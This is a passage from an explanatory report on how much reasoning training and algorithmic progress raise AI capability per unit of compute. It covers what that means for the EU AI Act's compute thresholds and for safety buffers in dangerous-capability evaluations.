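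Epoch's central estimate of the gain was a factor of about 10, with plausible values from 1 to 100, across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models. To separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, the researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running the newer model with extended thinking on and off. The two effects contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, a total gain of 10 would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

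This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply the earlier model with reasoning training, which Epoch considers plausible but can't confirm. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the earlier one, so the share of the gain credited to training probably includes some from extra thinking. With extended thinking on, its output was a further 10 to 20 times longer.

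Other errors could push the estimate up or down. Some models may have seen the test questions in training. The curve also treats the ordinary models as if they differed only in compute, although newer ones also had better algorithms. This makes extra compute look more effective than it was, so the method may underestimate the gain from reasoning.

Epoch compared average scores across its collection of benchmarks and found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of them and gains of more than five points on most of the rest. Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so reasoning could help with a smaller share of ordinary work than of benchmarks.

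### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The result depends on whether they define performance by loss or by benchmark scores.

Ho and colleagues, in the 2024 study of perplexity that left out post-training, fitted a curve of the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the "effective" number of parameters, D is the effective amount of training data, and the other letters on the right are constants. Better algorithms make both effective quantities grow each year, even if the actual model and dataset stay the same size. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, their growth rates add up. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

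The study's central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

In 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(a(c − d)),

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is a constant for each benchmark and σ is the standard S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This puts models on a common scale even if they never took the same tests. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65.

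The researchers then related capability to training compute F by

c = k log F + q,

where q stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Llama models, which gave an average of 0.168. For models at the frontier, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

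The plausible range is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The first two Llama families gave central estimates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gave 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed, and they trust its result less.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports an even faster rate. For each level of capability, it tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level between 2023 and 2025. This minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of about 60. Taking other evidence into account, the author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

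In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a 10-fold gain per year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6 times (1 to 50) |
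| MIRI | Least compute for each benchmark level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from several studies | 10 times (2 to 50) |

### What else explains the gap

Post-training could account for much of the difference between the first estimate and the others. If the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, and reasoning adds a single gain of 10 over two years, the combined gain is a factor of about 73 over the two years, or 8.5 a year. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli reports that Anson Ho, a lead author on both Epoch studies, guessed that recent progress measured purely by loss was somewhat slower than a factor of 3 a year. Ho also gave software a larger share of overall progress than Epoch's published figures did, apparently because of post-training enhancements.

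But the estimates also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to post-training. MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Those developers can train small models on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation, and the compute spent on the larger model doesn't count. Epoch cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models and still found a factor of 6, so distillation is unlikely to explain everything.

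Better pre-training data can also widen the gap, since a collection of textbooks would help a model answer exam questions more than it would help it predict an arbitrary web page. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that expert-written and synthetic data have raised scores on benchmarks and in applications, but probably not on perplexity. Its example is nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 for the original. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, and nanochat on carefully selected educational text. The essay attributes a factor of 8 in the savings to better data and a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, though both figures are guesses.

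Some of the measured progress may come from larger scale rather than new ideas. Epoch describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations) and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A field that adopted the transformer once and then only built bigger models would therefore appear to make algorithmic progress every year. For the same reason, the perplexity estimate of 2.7 may overstate how quickly researchers invented better methods. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the trend to 10²³.

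The fastest estimates are the most sensitive to a few unusual models. Epoch notes that fitting lines to a handful of points has sometimes produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train specifically for the tests. According to Epoch, no existing estimate fully captures post-training because developers publish too little about how much compute they spend on it.

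Prices offer a partial check on the perplexity estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a factor of about 3 to algorithms. This is similar to the perplexity estimate, but it measures the cost of running models rather than the efficiency of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the fall in the cost of answers mainly to distillation, which lets small models do what once required large ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, so a falling price per answer doesn't show that training has become more efficient.

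### The Capabilities Index

Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with a different scale and newer data. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra first on the index, at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The index combines benchmark scores, so it includes any gains in those scores from post-training, longer thinking or a better harness.

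Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year up to April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch gives a similar figure for the index itself, about 90% faster. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the training used for reasoning models is a likely cause. But the acceleration appears to have begun several months before OpenAI released o1, and the test for acceleration is unreliable. It gave false positives 38% of the time on average when the researchers ran it on artificial data with no acceleration.

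A single number also doesn't show how models differ by skill. Astra leads on Epoch's mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. The developers of published benchmarks don't always use the same scaffold for every model, so part of a difference in the index may come from the scaffold.

### What a compute threshold misses

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which subjects it to stricter rules. The largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU's count includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training, but it doesn't measure how much the model improved.

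Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and spends another 20% on teaching it to reason. The total is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold of 10²⁵. With a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the model would score on some benchmarks like an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold. The presumption of systemic risk wouldn't apply to it, but the European Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk.

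More training compute doesn't always mean a more capable model. Epoch explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 2.65 on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

The Commission's guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough guide, such a company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined, Minerva's fine-tuning used the most, at about 10%, while prompts and scaffolds use no training compute. The rule may be a sensible way to decide who has to write the documentation, but a modification can greatly increase a model's capability while staying well below the threshold.

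A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and argues that governments must lower their thresholds accordingly. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in two years at the slowest of these rates, and about 3 × 10²¹ at the fastest. If the trend continued for long enough, developers could train dangerous models on computers too small for anyone to monitor.

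How soon that happens depends partly on whether small developers benefit as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most efficiency gains appear only at large scale, and that progress for small developers has been much closer to the pace of hardware improvement. If so, a threshold would remain useful for longer than the frontier estimates imply. Distillation shortens that time, because a small developer can learn from a large model's output without paying for its training.

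Thresholds are still useful because few organisations can afford a very large training run, and a regulator can require those organisations to test their models before release. Enhancements are much cheaper. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost about $50,000. They conclude that rules for large training runs need to be combined with rules for post-training and deployment.

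### Strong elicitation and safety buffers

Evaluators can't rely on a plain prompt to test a model for dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available, such as good scaffolds, relevant tools and fine-tuning. Evaluators should also use repeated sampling whenever an attacker could check the results.

Even the best current test only sets a lower limit on what a model can do, because people may find better enhancements after its release. Developers can allow for this with a safety buffer, introducing protective measures before the model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold counted as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

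Compute-equivalent gains can help set the size of the buffer. Suppose that a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at half of a set of tasks, and that ten times the training compute triples the odds of success. To leave room for a future enhancement with a gain of 10, the developer should act when the score reaches 25%, because tripling odds of 1 to 3 gives even odds. For a gain of 100, it should act at 10%.

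The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of future gains, and nobody knows how much all future enhancements could add to a given model. Stronger elicitation during testing reduces the problem, because the buffer then has to cover only techniques that don't yet exist or that the evaluators missed. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also use a smaller buffer if it monitors customers' use and can restrict access when a new technique makes the model dangerous. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer restrict access, so the buffer has to cover anything anyone later does with the model.
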